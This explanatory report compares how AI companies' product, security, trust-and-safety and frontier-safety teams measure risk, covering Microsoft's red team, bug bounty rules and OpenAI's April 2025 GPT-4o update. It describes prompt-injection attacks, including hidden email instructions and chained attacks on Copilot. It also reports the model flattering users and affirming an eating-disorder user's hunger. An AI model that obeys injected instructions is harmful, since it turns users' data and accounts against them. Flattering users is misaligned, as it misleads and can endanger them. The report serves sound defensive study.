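# How different teams inside AI companies define and measure risk

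## Four teams and four ways of measuring risk

AI companies divide risk management among several teams. The teams use the word "risk" for different harms, count those harms in different units and have the power to stop different things. A chatbot's manager considers an update risky if it might drive users away. A security engineer thinks first of someone stealing the model, a content moderator thinks of abuse that users suffer today, and a biologist on a safety team thinks of a model that could help someone make a weapon. These differences matter when a company decides whether to release a model or how far up to pass a warning, because a fault that alarms one team may barely show in another team's figures.

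Four teams do most of the work of defining and measuring risk inside AI companies. The product team builds and ships a service and judges it by how users respond. The security team protects systems, data and model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model) from unauthorised access and action. The trust-and-safety team, a function that developed at social-media companies, writes the rules for what users may do, detects violations and acts against the accounts involved. The frontier-safety team tests whether the company's most capable models could cause or enable severe, large-scale harm.

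| Team | Main sources of harm | Whom or what it protects | Usual measure | What it can usually stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Bugs, poor answers, changes that users dislike | Users' experience, and the business that depends on it | Ratings, return visits, complaints, A/B tests | A feature or an update |
| Security | Intruders, dishonest insiders, errors that expose systems | Systems, data, model weights | Vulnerabilities and incidents, by likelihood and impact | Access, a connection, a piece of software |
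| Trust and safety | Users who break the rules, content that hurts people | Users and the people they might harm | Prevalence, number and severity of cases | A post, a conversation, an account |
| Frontier safety | Dangerous abilities, whether a person misuses them or the model acts on its own | The public at large | Test results against a capability threshold | A release or a stage of training, usually by advising the executives who decide |

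(An A/B test gives two versions of a service to two groups of users and compares their behaviour. Prevalence and capability thresholds get their definitions below.)

The table simplifies how companies divide this work. Titles and reporting lines vary, and one person may do two of these jobs. Other staff also take part in the decisions. Lawyers estimate liability and advise on what the company must report, policy staff deal with governments, and communications staff judge how the public will react. An executive who approves a launch may hear from all of them in the same meeting.

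Alex Stamos, who teaches at Stanford, tells students that "AI safety" means different things to different people. His *AI Safety Part I* (2026) sorts the field into four communities by the question each one asks. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, ask whether AI will kill us. Fairness researchers ask whether it discriminates, trust-and-safety staff ask how people are misusing it, and security staff ask how someone could hack it. His list does not include product managers, and fairness does not clearly belong to any of the four teams in the table. Security has the most settled meaning. The experts interviewed for the Axios article *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* all took it to mean protecting models from threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data. They disagreed about "safety". Some meant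 that a system should work reliably, as a self-driving car should stop at a red light, and others included deepfakes and bias.

### Formal definitions

The broadest definition in common use comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A companion vocabulary, ISO (2022), defines an effect as a deviation, good or bad, from what was expected, and an objective as a result to be achieved. Objectives can be financial or concern health and safety, and they can belong to a whole organisation or to one product.

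This definition is close to how a product team talks about risk. A redesign that might double the number of users or halve it carries risk in both directions. But the definition doesn't specify the objective, so someone has to choose one before measuring risk. An answer that injures a person who keeps returning has no effect on the objective if it is only that users return, but counts heavily if the objective includes users' health.

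Product-safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a manual by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, so risk in this sense covers only bad outcomes. The probability depends on how exposed people are to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Many practitioners multiply probability by severity, though the guide defines risk only as a combination of the two.

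Two other concepts in the guide are relevant to chatbots. Suppliers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that can result from readily predictable behaviour, and vulnerable consumers, such as children or people who cannot understand a warning. A company that follows the guide therefore cannot dismiss a harm merely because the user went against the instructions. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ISO traditions and gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI, on the ground that the main aim there is to protect life and physical integrity.

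Security staff use a definition with more components. American federal agencies follow the version from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens an entity. Risk is typically a function of the event's likelihood and its adverse impact. Information-security risks arise from a loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) or availability (a system stops working). The analyst traces how a threat source sets off a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and leads to an impact.

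The threat source can be an accident or a failure as well as an attacker. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. The impact can fall on individuals, other organisations or the nation, as well as on the organisation's own mission and reputation. But the chain requires an information system with a weakness in it, so it doesn't easily cover harm that reaches people while every system works as its engineers built it.

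Trust-and-safety teams count. Their standard measure is prevalence, the share of all posts, views or conversations that break a rule. In Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) the company argued for counting views and ignoring how long a post stays up: hate speech that people see a million times in ten minutes is far worse than a post they see ten times in thirty. Facebook's parent company still uses the measure. As Meta's *Prevalence* explains, staff draw a sample of views, label each one as violating or not, and compute

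prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views.

A prevalence of 0.20% means 20 violating views in every 10,000. For very rare violations, the sample contains too few cases for an estimate, so Meta reports only an upper limit. The figure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. Meta says it assumes that impact is proportional to views. For fake accounts, it counts accounts instead of views because it assumes that impact grows with the number of active fake accounts, even if nobody sees them.

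A percentage of this kind treats a mild insult and a death threat as one view each. One way to repair that is to weight each kind of violation by its severity and add up the results:

weighted prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where p is the prevalence of a kind of violation and w its weight. If a death threat weighs 100 times as much as an insult, then threats at 0.01% of views count for as much as insults at 1%. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice is a moral judgement as much as a technical one. Meta has published prevalence separately for each kind of violation and let severity decide what staff do first. Facebook compared its removal queue to triage in an emergency room. Under the policy that Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes, the company looks proactively for illegal and high-severity violations and relies more on user reports for the rest.

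The same method is now used for chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 people per 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures describe the state of users, not how often the model fails, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change them substantially. The model's failures are even harder to measure. Clinicians who rated whether its replies were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

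Frontier-safety teams measure what a model can do, because the events they worry about have mostly not happened and so can't be counted. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then had to use stronger safeguards, but reaching the threshold did not rule out a release.

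A threshold assumes some level of harm, and even one company may use two different levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. According to the summary Stamos gives his students, the company's older Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because one follows legal requirements and the other the company's own evolving practice.

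### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company runs a general-purpose chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day. In 1 conversation out of 5,000, the chatbot gives dangerous advice about the dose of a medicine. That makes 2,000 dangerous answers a day, or 0.02% of conversations.

Suppose the fault arrived with a new version, which the product team had compared with the old one in an A/B test. Each group supplied 100,000 ratings, of which 90% were favourable. About 20 people in the new group received a dangerous answer. If all of them had rated the answer unfavourably, approval would have dropped by at most 0.02 percentage points. Chance alone makes the gap between two groups of this size vary by about 0.13 points (one standard error), more than six times as much. To detect a drop that small with the usual statistical settings, the team would need about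 35 million ratings in each group, which is a week of the service's entire traffic with every user leaving a rating.

Not all 20 would complain, because people who ask a chatbot for a dose generally do not know the right answer. They may also prefer a clear, confident reply to one that sends them to a pharmacist, so the ratings could even go up.

The security team finds no breach and no vulnerability to patch. Nobody broke in, no data leaked and the service stayed up. The same wrong dose would be a security incident if an outsider had caused it by poisoning the training data or hiding an instruction in a web page that the chatbot read.

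The trust and safety team treats the 2,000 cases a day as a caseload, but the cases are hard to find. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, reviewers would expect to find two, which would tell them only that the true rate is probably between about 0.002% and 0.07%. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, they would have to label about 1.9 million conversations. So the team builds an automatic detector that catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it finds 1,800 real cases and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 are real. At five minutes a flag, the review would take more than 8,000 hours a day. OpenAI described the same trade-off in its work on suicidal conversations and compared it to testing for a rare disease.

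A second difficulty is that the team's strongest tool, suspending an account, doesn't help here. No user has broken a rule, and the dangerous words came from the company's own model. Trust and safety can describe the harm better than anyone else at the company, but only the people who train the model and run the product can remove it.

Suppose that 1 in 100 recipients follows the advice and that 1 in 10 of those suffers a serious injury. The fault then seriously injures two people a day, or 730 a year. This is plainly a risk to users under the definition in Guide 51, and asking a chatbot about medicine is a highly foreseeable use.

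It is still outside the frontier-safety team's field. Mistaken dosing fits none of the categories in OpenAI's framework, which are large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The injuries also happen one at a time in separate households, so the yearly total could pass 50 deaths without any single incident coming near that number, although a lawyer might argue that the faulty release is itself the incident. The team's tests measure dangerous capabilities, but this harm comes from a model's mistakes, so a model that gets doses wrong may look less worrying than one that gets chemistry right.

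All four teams have counted correctly. Whether anyone fixes the fault depends on which of their measurements can delay a release, and on whether the person who notices the fault can reach someone able to act.

### Launch gates and escalation

A launch gate is the point at which someone must approve a release. The approver has to act on a test result only if the company has made that a rule in advance. A test that a model must pass before release is called a blocking evaluation. The approver may weigh any other result against a deadline or a competitor's announcement.

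Gates can catch faults that live traffic hides, because testers choose the questions. Suppose that 1 in 50 conversations in the invented case concerns a dose. Then the error rate among those conversations is 1 in 100, and a test of 1,000 dosing questions should turn up about ten dangerous answers. That test would take an afternoon and would reveal the problem that the A/B test missed. OpenAI runs similar tests, which it calls offline evaluations, and deliberately fills them with difficult cases. It cautions that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. However, these tests only cover subjects that someone has thought to include, so a company that had never listed medicine doses as a hazard would not have a test for them.

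Risk checks are no longer limited to the public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to customers. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Both documents are the company's accounts of its own practice and plans, and in September it was still working on the framework that would codify the documentation requirement.

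Companies assign responsibility for risk decisions to different people. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frontier-safety frameworks and found that Anthropic gave the final word on whether some measures suffice to its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive together. Microsoft assigned responsibility to executive officers, OpenAI to a Safety Advisory Group, and Google to an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. Running the tests is thus often a separate job from holding the decision right, which is the recognised authority to stop or approve something. Under OpenAI's framework, if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

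Escalation means passing a warning to people with more authority or different expertise. Unlike a gate, which is scheduled, an escalation begins whenever someone notices a possible problem. The warning can go to an executive, to a team that knows the subject, or outside the company, as when trust-and-safety staff report a user to the police. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators or the press, among other sources. Its AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how staff decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

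With two plans and four teams, the first label on a report matters a great deal. Suppose a pharmacist writes to the invented company about a wrong dose. If the support agent files the message as a complaint about answer quality, it goes on the product team's list of improvements, where the team weighs it against requests for new features. If the agent files it as a safety incident, the company starts an investigation. The agent may have a minute to choose. Escalating every report would not solve the problem, because senior staff would soon face the hundred thousand false alarms that the detector raised.

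### What companies disclose, and what older standards contain

Outsiders can see little of this process. Companies publish frameworks about frontier risk, transparency reports about content and statements about security certificates, and each kind of document mostly covers one team's field. How the teams share findings, and whose view prevails when they disagree, usually becomes public only after something has gone wrong, through postmortems, court filings and former staff. Even within the frontier frameworks, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies required senior review of risk evaluations but rarely explained what information the reviewers consider or how they compare it with the thresholds. Most of the frameworks also were vague about whether the responsible people would have enough resources, or didn't mention it.

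The comparison was mainly between the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta and international standards for managing risk. The frameworks tended to leave their definition of risk implicit. OpenAI referred explicitly to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and Microsoft's wording implied something similar. The thresholds described capabilities or catastrophic scenarios in words and were only loosely linked to the likelihood or severity of harm, so it was unclear whether the same tier meant the same amount of risk in biology as in cybersecurity. For contrast, Ziosi and colleagues cite aviation, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

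Even the word "evaluation" has two meanings. In the standards, risk evaluation means comparing the level of risk with what the organisation has agreed to accept. In an AI company, a model evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A manager who hears that "the evaluations are finished" could reasonably believe that someone has judged the risk, when staff have only tested the model's abilities.

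People from standards organisations helped write the memo and might be expected to value settled terms, but the companies' frameworks have useful features that the general standards rarely have, such as early indicators that trigger deeper testing and channels for reporting serious incidents. The standards are often abstract, and committees revise them only every few years. Some of the criticism is also out of date. OpenAI's newer framework attaches numbers to severe harm, and the company says it estimates both severity and probability for three of its four categories. It still describes the tiers in words, and it calls most of the descriptions for loss of control exploratory.

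Adopting the older standards' vocabulary would not settle what "risk" means inside a company, because the standards define it differently. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of objectives, so a company that adopted it would still have to say whose objectives count. Under Guide 51, the 2,000 wrong doses would be a risk to people from the start, regardless of their effect on the company's ratings.

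## Security: how Microsoft's red team widened its definition of risk

Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018. A red team attacks or provokes a system to find its failures before others do. Microsoft's team first looked for conventional security flaws and inputs that fool machine-learning models. A few years later, its members were also talking to chatbots while posing as people who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team came to treat both kinds of work as one job. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. All the authors worked at Microsoft and chose which cases to publish, so the paper is better evidence of how the team thinks than of how safe the products were.

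### The threat model

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route and to whom. The Microsoft team's version has five main parts:

- **System:** the model or the complete application under test, including any databases, tools and filters around the model.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.
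- **Techniques:** the steps that lead to the failure. Where possible, the team labels them with terms from two public catalogues of attacks kept by MITRE, an American research organisation.
- **Weakness:** whatever in the system makes the failure possible.
- **Impact:** what happens as a result, such as stolen data or harmful content.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the model with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them and shows the user a malicious link. In this technique, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a language model was only supposed to process. The weakness it exploits is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from other text. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

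The team plans its tests by starting with the impacts that could plausibly occur and working back to the ways of causing them, because starting from clever attacks may turn up failures that don't matter to anyone. The likely impacts depend on the product as much as on the model. For example, the same language model poses much more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

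The threat model has no entry for probability, although likelihood is half of NIST's definition of risk. It records how a harm could happen, so the team has to estimate separately how often it would. The team only identifies risks and leaves the remedies to the product teams, which have the resources to develop them. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not mention the team having any power to delay a launch.

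### An outdated component and a user in distress

Two of the paper's five case studies show how far the team stretched the model.

| | Video-processing service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker | A user in distress |
| Technique | Uploading a malicious file | A conversation over several turns |
| Weakness | An outdated software component | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Unauthorised privileges inside the system | Possible damage to the user's mental health |

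The first is an ordinary security failure in an AI product. A flaw in a component that handled video files could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The service's engineers updated the component to a secure version and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The red team could then repeat the attack to check that it no longer worked.

In the chatbot case, testers held conversations as users who were grieving, wanted mental-health advice or expressed an intent to harm themselves. They were working with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. The guidelines would include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and potential harms sorted by severity, but they were unfinished when the paper came out. The paper gives no failure rate for any chatbot. The security vocabulary fits this case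 badly because the users aren't attackers. The record lists "defense evasion" among the tactics, a term for getting past a system's protections, which a grieving person is not trying to do.

Still, the wider definition let the team record harm that a search for intruders would miss. The invented chatbot that gives wrong doses of medicine would fit the same form: an ordinary user asks a question, the model's training is inadequate, and the impact is an injury. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone extracts it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training. They criticise most AI safety research for assuming that the user is an adversary.

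### Why harmful content is harder to assess

In the video case, the attacker gained access that the system's owners had not granted, which engineers can establish from the system's permissions. The distressed user, by contrast, is allowed to use the chatbot and read its replies. Testers have to judge the content of each reply because permissions can't show whether it is acceptable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues identify three things a tester still doesn't know after obtaining a harmful reply. One is how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce such a reply again, because the model's output varies between attempts. Testers can repeat the prompt, but a run of harmless replies doesn't rule out further failures. If the true failure rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty harmless replies in a row are therefore still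 compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The second unknown is the cause. Engineers could trace the video flaw to one component and replace it, but usually nobody can identify the part of a model that produced a cruel reply. It is therefore hard to predict which other prompts would have the same effect. A fix may also create new problems, so Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

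The third is how harmful the reply was, if at all. The team found that a language model can grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but that human specialists are needed to judge replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Even specialists disagree, as OpenAI found when clinicians rated its model's replies to users in crisis. Harm also depends on the setting, since a frank description of a suicide may belong in a novel but endanger a reader who is planning suicide.

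A model's outputs can be biased as a group even when no single output is wrong. In another case study, the team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts about, for example, a secretary and a boss. One picture of a male boss would not show bias, so the testers generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand.

The paper contrasts all this with traditional security flaws, which it calls reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. The contrast is weaker for AI products, because prompt injection, a security problem, also succeeds only some of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that developers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, and advise them to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output.

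### Which reports count as vulnerabilities

Companies also learn of flaws from outside researchers, and many pay for reports through bug bounty programmes. The rules of these programmes define security risk in practice, because staff use them to decide whether to accept a report and how much to pay.

Microsoft grades security flaws in AI systems as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the grade drops to Important. For flaws that reveal information, the grade depends on how confidential the information is. Copying a model by studying its answers is Critical if the model is confidential and Low if it is public.

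Microsoft does not grade harmful content by severity. It lists eleven categories, including help with chemical weapons, encouragement of self-harm, unfair treatment of demographic groups and profanity, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. A report about nerve agents can therefore receive the same formal classification as one about swearing. Staff consider how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. The company says it handles content this way "at this stage", so it may add grades later.

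The payments follow the same division. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer assistant, pays researchers up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code and up to $8,000 for a Critical case of "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. The programme doesn't cover content reports, but researchers can submit them through the same online portal under the heading "AI derived harm".

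OpenAI and Google have organised their bug bounty programmes differently. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme, to cover abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff from the two programmes can pass reports to each other. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single Google programme that combines the company's rules for security and abuse of AI products. The details of Google's scope below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

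| | Microsoft (Copilot) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as a security flaw | Flaws graded Moderate or higher | Access beyond a user's permissions | Changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive data, extracting a model's parameters |
| Eligible as a safety or abuse problem | None in this programme | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, ways around account bans | Some abuse problems, under the same rules as security |
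| Goes to another channel | Harmful content, to "AI derived harm" | Some dangerous content, to occasional private programmes | Harmful content, to the feedback function in each product |
| Not eligible | Leaks of the system prompt; injections that affect only the attacker | General jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language | Jailbreaks and prompt injections in themselves |

(An agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing the web. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model.)

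Google may judge a report by its result, which would explain why it excludes prompt injection but pays for reports of data theft, even though an attacker might use prompt injection to steal the data. A report earns nothing for showing only that a model can be persuaded to follow a stranger's instructions, but it can earn $20,000 for showing that this can be used to alter someone else's account. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, states this principle explicitly in its rules for an AI coding agent. A report must show that the agent reached something outside the repository (the project's store of code) to which a user assigned it, or that its changes took effect without the required review.

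OpenAI's safety programme goes further, since a report about an agent can qualify if it shows "plausible and material harm". But the company has also adopted the security team's preference for faults that are easy to repeat. An attack that uses text to hijack a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. One that works 20% of the time does not, although an attacker who tried it on 1,000 people could expect about 200 victims.

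For dangerous information, all three companies have used a test close to the "marginal risk" in OpenAI's safety framework. Microsoft's category for weapons covers information not readily available to the public. OpenAI excludes answers that anyone can easily find with a search engine, and Google (2023) excluded harmful answers already available online. The test makes sense for a recipe, because a model that repeats a public document adds little to what a criminal could do. It doesn't help with the distressed user, because a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person to commit suicide can do great harm even if similar encouragement is easy to find online.

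According to SecurityWeek, Google keeps content problems out of its bounty because it considers a reward programme the wrong format for them. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback function records the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of unknown causes, since an engineer can learn very little from a screenshot of one bad reply. However, a researcher who suspects a pattern of harmful replies has no financial reason to spend weeks documenting it.

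Narrow rules also help keep reviewers from being overwhelmed by reports. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its separate bounty programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the decision to a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed reviewers. If companies paid for reports of every offensive reply, they could expect many more submissions.

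OpenAI's safety and security bounties differ widely in size. When the safety bounty launched, a report could earn up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. By November 2026, the company was offering nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026). The gap doesn't directly measure how serious OpenAI considers each kind of harm, because a bounty also reflects how much skill the search takes and what a criminal might pay for the same flaw.

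The wider industry divides reports in much the same way. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% included model theft and 71% prompt injection, but 45% included harmful output, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucinations (false statements by a model). The paper also found that most of the 320 recorded incidents involving these companies concerned content safety, whereas the companies' policies concentrated on technical flaws. The incident database relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases, so it probably overstates the share of harms that are visible to the public, such as offensive chatbot output, relative to less visible ones, such as data theft.

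Some companies are now trying to grade content failures as well. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for scoring software flaws. The scale would cover users who deliberately defeat a safeguard, but it would not obviously apply to a user in distress who hasn't defeated one.

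### A dispute over Copilot

The security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot to Microsoft. According to the security site HackingPassion, they included a leak of the system prompt, a way around a restriction on uploaded files, and a way to run commands inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain whatever happens in it. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", and Russell publicly disagreed. The security company TecnetOne says Microsoft closed them because they did not meet its official criteria, and describes the dispute as being over whether such behaviour is a real threat or a known limitation of language models.

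Microsoft's published rules explain at least part of the decision. They don't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, and they exclude prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The same principle could explain the decision on the sandbox report, if the commands ran in an area that contained only Russell's own session. About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, Reprompt, which did affect someone other than the attacker. HackingPassion reports that after one click by the victim, an attacker could take the victim's conversation history and other data.

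Microsoft therefore applied a fairly consistent rule, which helps researchers decide where to spend their time. The best argument for Russell's side comes from the company's own red team. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers first used prompt injection to learn about a system's internal functions, which by itself harmed no one, and in later steps they extracted private user data. An outside researcher who had found and reported only the first step would probably have received the same answer as Russell.

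## Product: the ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. The problem came from the product team's attempt to improve a popular service, not from an attack, and the measurements the team trusted most all supported the release.

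The most detailed account is OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem of the kind engineers write after an outage, published on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on the outline of events but differ on how clearly staff had recognised the problem before launch.

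Some of the updated model's answers were silly. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other answers could have hurt someone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT responded with "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

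### The checks before launch

OpenAI's postmortem lists four kinds of checks, in the order below.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block a release? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of prompts | Not described as blocking | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experts, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Not described as blocking | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
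| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, in part | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Not described as blocking | Users liked it |

Only some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, and those mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, though the postmortem doesn't make clear whether a poor result would have delayed a release. It used its evaluations for hallucination and deception more to track progress over time than to block a launch directly.

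OpenAI lists two further checks under safety evaluations, but they applied only to certain releases. Staff tested potential frontier models under the company's Preparedness Framework, and red teams examined frontier models and risky new kinds of product. The April update adjusted the personality of an existing model, so it probably counted as neither a frontier model nor a risky new product. It was the fifth major update since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, and OpenAI had expected it to be "fairly subtle".

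The model had therefore passed a test, required for launch, of how it responded to users who asked for help with a crime. No such test covered whether it would encourage a well-meaning user in a foolish or dangerous plan. OpenAI conceded that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it already tracked. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test to check whether a new version followed that rule.

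### How ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour after initial training, first with examples of ideal responses and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Staff set the weight of each signal.

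For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

An invented example shows how such a signal can change a model. A user presents a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. Suppose the older signals score the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the older signals share the rest, the totals are

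frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank answer scores higher when w is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the training rewards flattery, although nobody intended this and the older signals still give the frank answer a higher score.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

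The A/B test could not correct this error because it relied partly on the same ratings, and a model that has learned to earn approval should do well on such a test. In the invented case of the wrong medicine doses, the dangerous answers were too rare to affect the ratings, but a much larger test could have detected them. With the ChatGPT update, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users preferred the flattering version.

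Return visits had much the same weakness as a measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a service they find useful, which is surely true of most users.

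People may also return because they have come to depend on the chatbot. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company can't conclude from rising usage that its users are doing well.

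### The decision to launch

The offline results and the A/B test were favourable, but a few testers had doubts, and OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. By its own account, the company considered whether to hold the update back on the testers' subjective impressions alone, and decided to launch because users had responded well, a decision it called "the wrong call" a week later.

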